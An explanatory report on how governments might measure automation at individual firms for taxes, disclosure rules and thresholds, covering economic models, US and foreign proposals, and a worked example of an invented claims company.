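# Measuring automation at the firm level for tax and regulation

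## What firm-level automation is and why governments want to measure it

Firm-level automation is the degree to which a company uses machines or software for work that people did, or would otherwise have done. Economists have studied automation across industries and countries for decades. Governments now want to measure it at individual companies because they are considering taxes, reporting duties and safety rules that would depend on how much a firm automates or how heavily it uses artificial intelligence (AI). Such a rule requires a number for each firm, or at least a yes or no, that holds up if the firm's accountants challenge it.

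Much of governments' interest in measuring automation comes from its effect on tax revenue. In the United States, employers and workers share payroll tax, a charge on wages that funds pensions, health care and disability benefits. A firm that replaces a worker with software stops paying payroll tax on that worker's wages. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Ramzanali's list includes four taxes that employers would pay for automating: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and a reform that would tax labour and capital alike. In August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced a bill in Congress intended to protect workers from mass unemployment (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Casar argues that the present system pays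 companies to automate because it taxes wages but not AI.

### Automation as a change in who does a task

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, define automation as a machine or program taking over a task that a person did or would have done. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word can mean almost any new machine. They treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport, and for each task the producer uses either people or capital, in which they include software. In augmentation, a machine or program helps a person who still does the task.

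Their model puts the tasks of an industry on a line from N − 1 to N, in order of how much better people are at them than machines. Capital does the tasks below a cut-off, I, and only people can do the tasks above it. Automation raises I, while new kinds of work for people, such as app development or database design, raise N. The labour share is the part of value added (a firm's revenue less what it buys from other firms) that goes to wages. In the simplest version of the model, where each task keeps a fixed share of total spending, the labour share equals N − I. If N is 1 and I rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the labour share falls from 70% to 50%.

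Total wages need not fall when the labour share does, because the wage bill equals value added times the labour share. Automation lowers the labour share by shifting tasks away from people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. It also cuts costs, which raises output and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks. In the example above, value added would have to grow by 40% to keep the wage bill unchanged. Some technologies raise value added by much less. Acemoglu and Restrepo's example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but probably saved little because it is generally thought to be poor.

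A firm that replaces an old machine with a better one has not automated anything new, however much it spent, because a machine already did the task. Automation always lowers the labour share within an industry, whereas tools that make people more productive at the tasks they keep should barely change it. Economists can therefore look for a fall in an industry's labour share as a sign of automation.

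Nobody observes *I* directly, however. Acemoglu and Restrepo take the change in an industry's labour share, subtract what changes in wages and the price of capital can explain, and treat the remainder as a change in how tasks are divided between people and machines. They estimate that displacement reduced US labour demand by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987 and by 0.7% a year between 1987 and 2017. To separate displacement from new tasks, they assume that an industry does not automate and create new tasks at the same time, and they use five-year averages to smooth out errors in the data. This method is reasonable for studying 61 industries over thirty years, but it is poorly suited to calculating one company's tax.

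### Why headcount does not reveal it

If a company had 100 employees last year and has 60 today, its payroll records show the drop but not the cause. Software may have taken over the work of the other 40, or the remaining 60 may have better tools and work faster. A contractor may be doing the work, or the company may have less work because customers left.

Automation and augmentation can be hard to tell apart, even by direct observation, because the distinction depends on how finely one divides the tasks. For example, a claims handler who used to read the file, decide the claim and write the letter may now let a program draft the letter. This is automation if writing the letter counts as a task of its own, but augmentation if the task is handling the whole claim, which a person still does. According to Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, one of the main obstacles to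 taxing displacement is that it is hard to distinguish from augmentation and from ordinary productivity growth.

The words "would have done" in the definition cause another problem, because they include people a firm never hires. A growing firm that installs software instead of hiring 40 people has automated as much as a firm that replaces 40 employees with software, but none of its workers has lost a job. Drafts of SB 951, California's bill on technological layoffs, would have applied to this case by requiring notice from any employer that stopped hiring because of AI. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the version that became law in September 2026 covers only mass layoffs, relocations and terminations.

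### Work that crosses the firm's boundary

Automation is harder to measure in a firm than in an industry because a firm can contract work out, for example to freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used payments data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to measure how much firms paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr and how much they paid AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the marketplaces' share of business spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of that drop may have other causes. But where AI did replace a freelancer, the client automated a task without changing its headcount or payroll tax.

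Headcount can also rise when a firm automates. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, examined 55,390 French firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and together accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Their labour shares fell, as the task model predicts, but they employed more people because they grew at the expense of competitors. According to MIT News, hours worked at the adopting firms rose by 10.9%, while a rise of 20 percentage points in an industry's robot use cut employment across that industry by 3.2%. A French layoff tax in those years would have tended to fall on the firms without robots.

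### Four uses of a measure

The accuracy a measure needs depends on how a government uses it. Published statistics need the least, because some firms' overstatements partly cancel others' understatements in the total, and firms gain little by misreporting. Researchers have long wanted such figures. Raj and Seamans (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Labor, Productivity, and the Need for Firm-Level Data*, complained that the standard robot data were broken down only by country and industry, so researchers could not use them to study firms, and that there were no public data on AI use. The counts that newspapers quote today come from employers' own announcements. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, cites one by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months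 of 2026, 21% of the total.

A disclosure duty is more demanding, since each firm must answer for its own figure. US law already makes larger employers give advance notice of mass layoffs. California's existing rules did not require employers to say when AI was the reason, according to a state Assembly committee's analysis of SB 951. The new law adds that requirement from July 2027. If AI or other automated technology caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the notice must list the job functions that the technology will automate, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. The employer must therefore judge what caused the layoffs and what counts as substantial, even though it may prefer to say nothing. New York has required employers to disclose AI-related layoffs since 2025, but Giella reports that no employer cited AI in a notice in the year after the change. Connecticut's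 version took effect in October 2026, and a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would create a national one.

Governments can also use a measure to apply a threshold, the level at which a rule takes effect. The measure then only has to put each firm on the correct side of the threshold. A rough count is enough for firms far from it, but a small error can misclassify a firm close to it. One draft of SB 951 set the threshold at 25 displaced workers in any 30-day period. A company that cut 40 jobs in March would have crossed it, but one that cut 20 in March and 20 in May would not. Splitting layoffs to stay below the threshold is a form of gaming, which means changing conduct, or the count itself, so that the measured quantity falls while the thing it stands for does not.

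The most demanding use of an automation measure is as a tax base, the quantity to which a tax rate is applied. Each unit of the base costs the firm money, so errors matter everywhere on the scale, not just near a threshold, and the firm and the tax authority have opposing interests in the result. Automation can't be measured directly, so a tax would have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Faivre and Cen say that an authority must be able to verify the base from records, and that how closely the base must track displacement depends on the tax's purpose. In their account, a tax meant to discourage firms from replacing people has to track that replacement, while one meant to raise money for those who lose out can fall on profits or sales without establishing cause.

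Several candidate proxies come from the AI industry. A token is the small unit of text or data, often a word or part of one, that an AI model reads and writes, and most providers bill by the token. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens and spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Training compute is the calculation used to build a model, and inference compute is the calculation used each time it runs. A company that rents a finished model adds only to inference compute. Other proxies come from company accounts, such as depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over the years the firm uses it. Depreciation is also part of the dispute over whether the tax system favours machines. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, denies that it does, on the grounds that firms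 can deduct wages in full but cannot always do so for equipment.

### An invented claims company

This example applies the measures to a made-up company that processes insurance claims. The company has revenue of $10 million a year and buys nothing from other firms. Its 100 claims handlers earn $60,000 a year each, or $6 million in total. It then cuts 40 of those jobs and spends $600,000 a year to get the same work done in one of four ways. Claims and revenue do not change. The example ignores severance pay and the cost of computers.

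| Route | What the $600,000 a year buys | Who or what now does the work | Is it automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI service | Use of an AI provider's model, billed by the token | A program on the provider's machines | Yes |
| 2. Own system | Four engineers at $150,000 each, who build a system on an open-weight model | A program on the company's machines | Yes |
| 3. Contractor with AI | A contract with an outside firm that uses AI | A program in the contractor's business | Yes, outside the company |
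| 4. Contractor abroad | A contract with a foreign firm that uses people | People in another country | No |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, so no provider meters its use.

The 40 handlers earned $2.4 million in total. The company paid $183,600 in payroll tax on those wages, at the employer's rate of 7.65%, and it stops paying that on every route. On route 2 it also employs the engineers and pays $45,900 in payroll tax on their wages. After subtracting the $600,000, the company saves between $1.9 million and $2 million a year on every route. It has 60 employees, or 64 with the engineers.

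Even the company's own managers may find it hard to tell routes 3 and 4 apart. They send out claims and get back decisions, and the contract may not specify whether a program or a person makes those decisions. The government loses $183,600 either way, so if its concern is lost revenue, it has no reason to treat the routes differently. If its concern is automation, it must tax route 3 or require firms to report it, and leave route 4 alone, but another firm, possibly in another country, holds the records that distinguish the two.

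## The view that automation cannot be singled out and broad taxes should be used

Many economists and tax lawyers think a government does not need to distinguish between the claims company's four routes. The company's profit rises by nearly the same amount on every route. Governments already tax profit and investment income, and most also tax consumer spending. On this view, a government worried about AI should adjust those taxes, because nobody can define automation well enough to tax it separately.

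### Gates, Summers and the problem of definition

The argument took its present form in 2017. In February, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for a tax on robots in an interview with the business site Quartz, reproduced in *Bill Gates* (Delaney 2017). Gates reasoned that a factory worker who does $50,000 of work pays income tax and social security tax on it, so a robot that does the same work should bring in a similar amount of tax. The money could pay people to look after the elderly or teach smaller classes. Gates accepted that the tax would slow automation, and thought a delay would give hard-hit communities time to adjust.

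Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, replied in March in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). He agreed that job losses were a grave problem but saw no reason to single out robots. He argued that boarding-pass kiosks and word processors also replace workers, and that vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He doubted that anyone could separate labour-saving activities from labour-enhancing ones, or that the US Internal Revenue Service could apply the distinction even if experts could draw it. Baker (2017), a progressive economist, liked the idea of the world's richest person proposing redistribution but thought the tax made no sense, and also questioned who would define a robot.

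In *A Taxing Dilemma*, the tax lawyer Robert Kovacev raises questions that a robot tax statute would need to answer, including whether a cash machine is a robot, whether software with no body counts, and whether the tax covers a machine that helps a worker without replacing anyone. Maryland's courts faced a simpler version of the problem when state officials charged an amusement tax on three Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, where mechanical animals put on a musical show. An appeals court rejected the charge because a "performance" requires human skill, which a pre-programmed robot lacks, so the show was closer to a jukebox. Kovacev doubts that judges would know how to treat a robot that composed its own songs.

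Robots are also hard to count. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy group, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A tax per robot would charge a factory with four small machines four times as much as a factory with one large machine that does the same work.

Some proposals avoid counting robots by charging whatever tax the displaced worker would have paid. The tax authority would then have to link each lost job to a particular machine, and payroll records do not show that link. Taxing the income robots generate would require dividing each firm's income between robots and people. Kovacev compares this to transfer pricing, the rules on what companies in the same group may charge each other, which is notorious for expensive disputes.

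These objections are strong against a general tax on automation but weaker against a narrow one. In 2017 Nevada imposed a 3% tax on fares for rides in fully autonomous vehicles, which it defined using an engineering standard that grades vehicles by how much of the driving they do. Lawmakers in Geneva proposed charging shops 10,000 Swiss francs a month for each automated checkout, defined as any payment device that customers can use without staff. An Italian bill would have added a percentage point to the corporate tax of any company whose production was run "predominantly" by AI and robotics, without defining any of those terms. Both European proposals stalled in committee.

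Kovacev would accept a narrow tax if one were politically necessary, provided it fell on a technology that lawmakers can define and customers cannot easily buy elsewhere. But a tax on robot baristas would protect only baristas, and influential industries would lobby for favourable treatment. An official list of taxable machines would also go out of date. South Korea has such a list but uses it to grant a tax credit, which gives firms a reason to report new equipment, whereas a tax would give them a reason not to.

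### Why a tax on an input distorts production

Even a perfect definition of automation would not answer the economists' objection that taxing it makes production less efficient. The objection relies on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* reduces to the advice not to tax intermediate goods, the things businesses buy to make other things. Suppose a machine can do a job for $100 and a person can do it for $110. A $15 tax on the machine makes the firm hire the person. The job then uses $10 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing because the firm did not buy the machine. A tax on the finished product would raise money and leave the firm free to use the cheaper method.

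The example assumes that the person could find other work worth $110. If the alternative is long unemployment, the loss is smaller and may vanish, so its size depends heavily on the forecast of job losses. Summers assumes that people can find other work. In his illustration, 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, which leaves 50 people free to produce something else. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building the robots. Summers would rather have the extra output and use some of it to protect the displaced workers.

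The claims company illustrates neutrality. Its AI service and its foreign contractor each cost $600,000 a year, so a 1% tax on AI tokens would be enough to send the work abroad. A profits tax would not favor either option. Cutting the 40 jobs adds $1.94 million to annual profit if the company builds its own system and $1.98 million if it chooses another option. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, the government collects an extra $407,000 to $417,000. But it loses $367,200 in payroll tax, which the company and the workers paid in equal shares, as well as the workers' income tax. The profits tax may therefore not cover the whole loss until the workers find new jobs.

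Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, draw on simulations by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In every simulated scenario, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, and the reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to owners of capital. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income rates, debt in 2056 would be below its present share of GDP. Gordon and Patel therefore want Congress to tax capital income more effectively, whether or not it comes from AI.

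The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubts that AI threatens the tax base. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, it calculates that labour's share of income, about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue dropped. The share has fallen by about 0.1% a year over the past 73 years. That history is reassuring only if AI resembles earlier technology, and a slower fall over many years could still leave revenue short of what governments need. ITIF's earlier paper, *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, adds that firms adopting better technology often win market share and then pay more corporate and payroll tax. This is consistent with the evidence that French firms that adopted robots hired more people.

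People who favour a neutral tax system disagree about what it would look like. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Tax Foundation opposes bills that would stop data centres from deducting equipment costs immediately, and prefers to tax the resulting profits. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) wants depreciation rules that treat automation and labour roughly alike. The first approach is neutral among investments, while the second is neutral between machines and people. Present law may not be neutral in either sense, because it subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centres, according to Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026).

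### Raising money and slowing adoption

Gates wanted the robot tax both to raise money and to slow automation. Gordon and Patel argue that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax.

Suppose the claims company can choose only between its 40 handlers and the AI service. A 30.6% tax on its $600,000 AI bill would replace the $183,600 of lost payroll tax, but the company would still cut the jobs. The handlers cost $2.58 million a year with payroll tax, so the AI tax would have to exceed 330% to save their jobs, and it would then raise nothing. At rates between these two, the government would collect more than the payroll tax it lost, but the handlers would benefit only if it spent the money on them.

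Other firms would save much less by automating, and a modest tax would deter them. It would tend to block the automation that saves least, such as the poor customer-service systems that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, and society loses little when such automation is delayed. A single rate can therefore raise money from some firms and deter others, though a higher rate would delay more automation at the expense of some revenue.

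Rep. Greg Casar, whose bill would tax AI tokens, accepts the delay. In an interview with the New York Times newsletter DealBook, reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), he said the tax would start low and rise if AI caused significant job loss. He said it would give workers time and that its revenue would grow with AI use, whereas corporate profits "could be related or unrelated" to AI. Gates renewed his call in August 2026, and it now covers AI tokens as well as robots, according to Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026).

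### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026), economists at the University of Virginia, set out which broad taxes a government should use and when. They describe two stages. In the first, machines do more and more of the work, but people still consume what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output, for example to build data centres and power plants. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

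Wage taxes can raise less revenue in the first stage. In the model, the most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is s/(1 + εs), where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to after-tax pay. If ε is 0.5, this maximum is 50% when the labour share is two-thirds. It falls to about 18% when the labour share is 20%, which is less than the 25% of GDP that all US taxes now raise.

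Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes instead. A constant tax at rate t on spending is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and on the wealth people start with, so 25% on spending matches 20% on both. People who live on their capital therefore pay it too. It does not discourage saving, because the rate is the same whether people spend their money now or later, whereas a tax on the ordinary return to capital makes later spending more expensive. Replacing every US tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. If evasion makes high rates impractical, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on capital as a second-best option.

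The same logic applies to the AI taxes now under discussion. A token tax makes sense in the first stage when a consumer buys the tokens, but it distorts production when a business does. Taxes on robots and computing power fall on capital, so they belong mainly to the second stage. Albrecht objects that a token tax that exempts businesses is just a sales tax on consumer AI services. The claims company would pay nothing under such a tax on any of the four routes. The tax authority would need to know whether a customer was a business, but it would have no reason to measure automation.

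In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they earn, so taxes on wages and human consumption miss them. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare this capital to a growing tree and ask how much people should harvest each year. In the simplest version, the answer equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, since taking more now leaves less to grow. With a different assumption about people's willingness to shift consumption over time, their example gives about 11%. They also point out that a company that reinvests everything may report little taxable profit. The tax would therefore have to cover everything the company accumulates, and the government would need a new way to measure that.

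### Profit moves, and it does not reveal where AI is in use

Profit is also hard to measure, and large companies can shift it between countries. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails for large multinationals and that governments "still need something new". If the claims company belonged to an international group, a sister company in a low-tax country could supply the $600,000 AI service for $2 million. The claims company's US profit would then rise by $584,000 instead of $1.98 million, and its extra tax would be $123,000 instead of $417,000. To stop this, an auditor would have to establish what the service is worth, and Kovacev expects the same kind of dispute from a robot tax.

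Supporters of broad taxes concede part of this. Gordon and Patel say that windfall profits are hard to capture, and Korinek and Lockwood say that an unusually high return may only be a reward for risk. Supporters can reply that firms could escape an AI tax too. ITIF notes that AI firms are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico for data centres, and Kovacev warns that firms might respond to a robot tax in San Francisco by moving their robots across the bay. ITEP would tighten the rules on offshore tax havens. Consumption is harder to move, because a government can tax a sale where the customer lives.

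In the United States the larger obstacle is political. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, a consumption tax that businesses collect at each stage of production, but the US does not, and Bloomberg Government reports that a new one would be unpopular. Holtz-Eakin says governments can keep taxing income and consumption, but he also says Congress will not raise capital gains taxes. Some of the broad taxes that economists recommend may therefore be harder to pass than a tax on AI.

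Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz also qualifies the economic case for neutrality. They find that when redistribution is costly, a government can do better by taxing technologies that replace workers, so that firms develop tools that help workers instead. The benefit fades once labour has lost most of its value. A government that imposed such a tax would again have to distinguish the two kinds of technology, which Summers thought impossible.

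A broad tax also doesn't show a regulator where AI is in use. The claims company would report the same profit whether a contractor's program or people abroad decided its claims. Summers would help workers whatever displaced them, through retraining, wage subsidies and possibly public jobs. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, would reform unemployment insurance. To run those programmes, a government needs to know who is out of work, and the cause matters less. But the programmes do not help California enforce a law that requires employers to disclose automation as a cause of layoffs, or help a safety regulator find out which insurers let a program decide claims. Both still need a definition of automation, and Kovacev's advice to write narrow definitions, backed by a technical standard where one exists, applies to them as much as to a tax.

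## The view that automation can be read from a firm's accounts

A firm that replaces people with machines pays less in wages and usually earns more profit. It already reports both figures to the tax office, along with any equipment it buys. Some economists and lawyers conclude that a government can tax automation without defining or counting robots. They also think the present system taxes work by people more heavily than work by machines, and that this gives governments good reason to tax automation.

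### How heavily the US taxes labour and machines

According to Pringle, Bill Gates complained in his August 2026 essay that employers pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually deduct the whole price of a robot at once. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018), in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, give an example of the possible result. A worker costs a firm $45,000 over some period, and a robot that does the same work costs $50,000. If tax benefits cut the robot's cost to $40,000, the firm buys the robot, although it costs more than the worker before those benefits.

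Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the size of the gap. Their effective tax rate on labour is the share of a firm's spending on a worker that the worker loses to tax or does not value:

effective tax on labour = [salary × (income tax rate + payroll tax rate) + benefits × (1 − 0.65)] ÷ (salary + benefits)

The calculation uses a payroll tax rate of 15.3%, which includes the employer's and the worker's halves, and an income tax rate of about 10%. It also includes a term based on research suggesting that workers value a dollar of benefits, such as health insurance, at about 65 cents. The result is 25.5%, or 33.5% if one also counts the welfare payments that people lose when they find work.

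The tax rate on a machine depends heavily on when the firm may deduct its cost, because later deductions are worth less than immediate ones. Under the fastest ordinary schedule, a firm deducts 10% of the price of a ten-year machine in the first year, 18% in the second and 14.4% in the third. If the firm can deduct the full price at once, the corporate tax no longer affects the decision to buy. At a 21% rate, the deduction on a $100,000 machine immediately saves the firm $21,000 in tax, so its net outlay is $79,000. If the machine earns $10,000 a year, the firm keeps $7,900 after tax, which is 10% of that outlay, the same return as without the tax. Only the tax that shareholders pay on their dividends and gains remains.

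A firm that borrows to buy the machine can deduct the interest as well. Bondholders pay about 16.8% in tax on average in these estimates, and corporations paid 17.5% in 2018, so a machine bought with debt and deducted immediately is taxed at a slightly negative rate.

Congress moved towards immediate deduction in steps. It let firms deduct an extra 30% of the price in the first year from 2002, and 50% for 2004. It brought back the 50% rate in 2008 and kept it until 2017, except for a period at 100% in 2010 and 2011. The 2017 tax law set the rate at 100% for 2018 to 2022. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and that faster deductions explain about half of the fall. The 2017 law cut the effective tax to about 5%. Michel writes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the 2025 tax law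 allows immediate deductions for equipment, research and factory buildings.

Critics say the same rules are not biased. The Tax Foundation argues that the 2025 law only gave short-lived assets the treatment that wages always had. Michel says the one remaining difference is the employer's half of payroll tax, which economists generally assume workers bear through lower pay. The two sides disagree mostly about which taxes matter. Michel counts what the firm pays, while Acemoglu and colleagues count everything lost between the firm's spending and the worker's benefit. If pay falls by the full amount of the payroll tax, employing a person costs the firm no more than before, so the tax gives it no reason to automate. The tax does raise the firm's costs where pay cannot fall, such as at the minimum wage. Even when workers bear the tax, it discourages some of them from working.

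The estimates also depend on method. Acemoglu and colleagues used the average rate that corporations actually paid, which was below the 21% set by law in 2018. The Congressional Budget Office used the legal rate, left out the extra first-year deductions, and found higher taxes on capital. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2023), in *Automation and Taxation*, found that tax rates on labour and capital stayed roughly constant over a decade in most European countries, but they caution that the European figures are not directly comparable. The gap may therefore be mainly American. The Cato Institute (2026) rejects the claim that the US undertaxes capital, and ITIF (2020) warns that a higher tax on machinery would significantly slow wage growth.

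### Taxing capital is not the same as taxing automation

*Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (Hemel 2020) sets out the popular argument that US tax law favours robots because it favours capital and robots are capital. People who accept this argument often want to raise taxes on all capital. That would also raise the cost of machines that replace no workers, such as a better printing press at a firm that already prints by machine.

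In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best tax rates would be 18.22% on labour and 26.65% on capital, compared with 25.5% and 10% in the 2010s. Moving to them would raise employment by 4.02%, and the government would then have no reason to tax automation separately. It would need only the payroll and capital records it already has, which is a strong argument for relying on accounts.

If Congress left those rates alone, the best automation tax in the model would be 10.15%. A firm would then replace a person only if the machine cut the cost of the task by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. Adding a small cut in the general tax on capital would work better, because it would encourage firms to use more machines in tasks that machines already do. But the automation tax would have to apply only to machines that take over a person's task, and a company's accounts do not show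 which machines those are.

The tax would stop only replacements that save very little, so it would not stop the claims company, which cuts the cost of 40 jobs by 77%. The usual example of a replacement that saves little is the supermarket self-checkout, because it takes over the cashier's task without making anyone more productive. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this ignores the useful work cashiers can do instead.

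### Smaller deductions and South Korea's credit

Abbott and Bogenschneider propose five ways to treat people and machines more equally. One is to take away tax deductions from heavily automated firms, much as US law withdraws some tax breaks from people as their income rises. The Treasury would reduce a firm's depreciation deductions once its level of automation passed a threshold. It would first have to write rules for measuring that level, so the proposal needs the separate measure of automation that the accounts were supposed to replace. Abbott and Bogenschneider also warn that firms might invest in other countries instead, and that smaller deductions would not replace the payroll taxes that fund social insurance.

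South Korea tried a simpler version. Firms could subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills, and in 2017 President Moon Jae-in's government announced a cut in this credit. Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* reported that the credit was then worth between 3% and 7% of the investment. The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025) reports that the credit fell from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, while small firms kept 7%. ITIF (2026) reports a bigger cut for large firms, from 7% to 3%.

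Commentators often call the 2018 cut in the tax credit the first robot tax, although no firm paid a new tax. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues studied the cut using robot installations by industry and the accounts of individual firms. Automation investment fell sharply in industries where many firms lost part of the credit, and the affected firms hired more people. Firms that had trouble raising money cut their investment overall, while the others moved away from robots.

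ITIF, which opposes robot taxes, reports that robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28% after the cut relative to Japanese ones. It also says the average effect on employment was statistically insignificant, and only firms without financial constraints shifted towards hiring. The fall in robots is therefore better established than the gain in jobs. But the fall in robots looks large for a change of two to four percentage points in the cost of a machine, so other differences between Korea and Japan may explain part of it.

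Korean firms had to declare their equipment to claim the credit, so the government did not have to measure automation. A government can use this method only while it still has a credit to cut. The method would also have missed the claims company, which buys no robots on any of its four routes. On route 2, the accounting rules for software determine whether the salaries of the company's engineers count as investment.

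### Taxes on layoffs

Another of Abbott and Bogenschneider's designs would charge firms for replacing workers. US states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if they lay off more people, so the states hold layoff records for each firm. A federal "automation tax" could use those records, and the Treasury would decide which layoffs were due to automation. Because Abbott and Bogenschneider expect firms to lay people off while Congress is still debating the tax, they would measure employment from a date before the law passed.

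Ramzanali, whose list includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers, cites a June 2026 poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. The poll question is based on the assumption that a government can identify such corporations.

A charge of $9,180 for each job lost at the claims company would cover one year of the payroll taxes that the government no longer collects from the company and its workers. Unless the Treasury investigated why the jobs were lost, the company would pay the same charge if it sent the work abroad or lost 40% of its customers. A growing rival that installed software instead of hiring would pay nothing.

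*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (October 2025), a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, calls for a robot tax on large corporations. The staff describe it as a "direct excise tax", meaning a tax on a particular good or activity, and propose spending the revenue on affected workers. They do not set a rate or say what would be counted to calculate the tax.

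The staff say that ending fast write-offs would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years, and that the 2025 tax law expanded such breaks by more than $360 billion. They also want employers to report layoffs caused by automation and to pay severance in shares to workers laid off because of AI. Both measures depend on establishing the cause of each layoff.

### A tax on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a different reason to tax replacement, which is that workers are also customers. In their model, N identical firms sell in the same market. A firm that automates a task saves the difference between the wage, w, and the cost of the AI, c. The displaced worker then spends less, and the firms together lose sales of:

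ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits. The firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/N of the lost sales. Every firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together, even if they can all see the result coming. The tax that corrects this charges each firm for the losses it causes its rivals:

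tax per automated task = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Suppose the claims company is one of ten such firms, and that λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3, the illustrative values Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use. A handler earns $60,000, so each lost job costs the industry $21,000 in sales, and the tax is $18,900 per job. The AI service costs $15,000 per job, a saving of $45,000 before the tax, so the company would still cut all 40 jobs. In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, and the tax prevents automation only of tasks where the saving is small.

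A profit tax would not discourage automation. It takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so the choice that gave the highest profit before the tax still gives the highest profit after it. Supporters of broad taxes want this neutrality, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider it a defect because they want firms to automate less.

They say a government could set the tax rate from industry-wide figures, but would need to know how much each firm had automated to collect the tax. They suggest mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. A rough measure might be enough, because the loss in their model grows with the square of the excess automation, so a tax that removed half of the excess would remove three-quarters of the loss.

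The model avoids the measurement problem by assuming that each automated task displaces exactly one worker, so a firm's automation rate equals the share of its workforce it lays off. In practice, the tax could easily become a tax on layoffs of any kind. That may not matter much if the aim is to address lost spending, because workers who lose their jobs to a foreign contractor also spend less.

The case for the tax depends on what happens to those workers. If they moved to better-paid jobs, η would be above 1, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that this makes any fixed policy fragile, because it commits a government in advance to one view of whether AI will replace workers or help them. They point out that the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about this.

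### Ratios of profit, sales and pay

Abbott and Bogenschneider also propose a "corporate self-employment tax" on companies whose ratio of profit to total pay exceeds a level that the Treasury sets for their industry. Because the ratio comes from the accounts, no one would have to find the cause of a layoff. In the US, people who work for themselves pay the social security taxes that an employer and a worker would otherwise share. By analogy, a company that produces without people would pay the wage taxes that it avoids.

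William Meisel would use revenue per employee to set the rate of his "automation tax", raising it as that figure grew. He prefers revenue to profit because companies can manipulate profit more easily. Abbott and Bogenschneider object that a tax on sales would be ruinous for discount shops, which have high sales and thin margins. But a ratio based on profit misses companies that make losses, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable.

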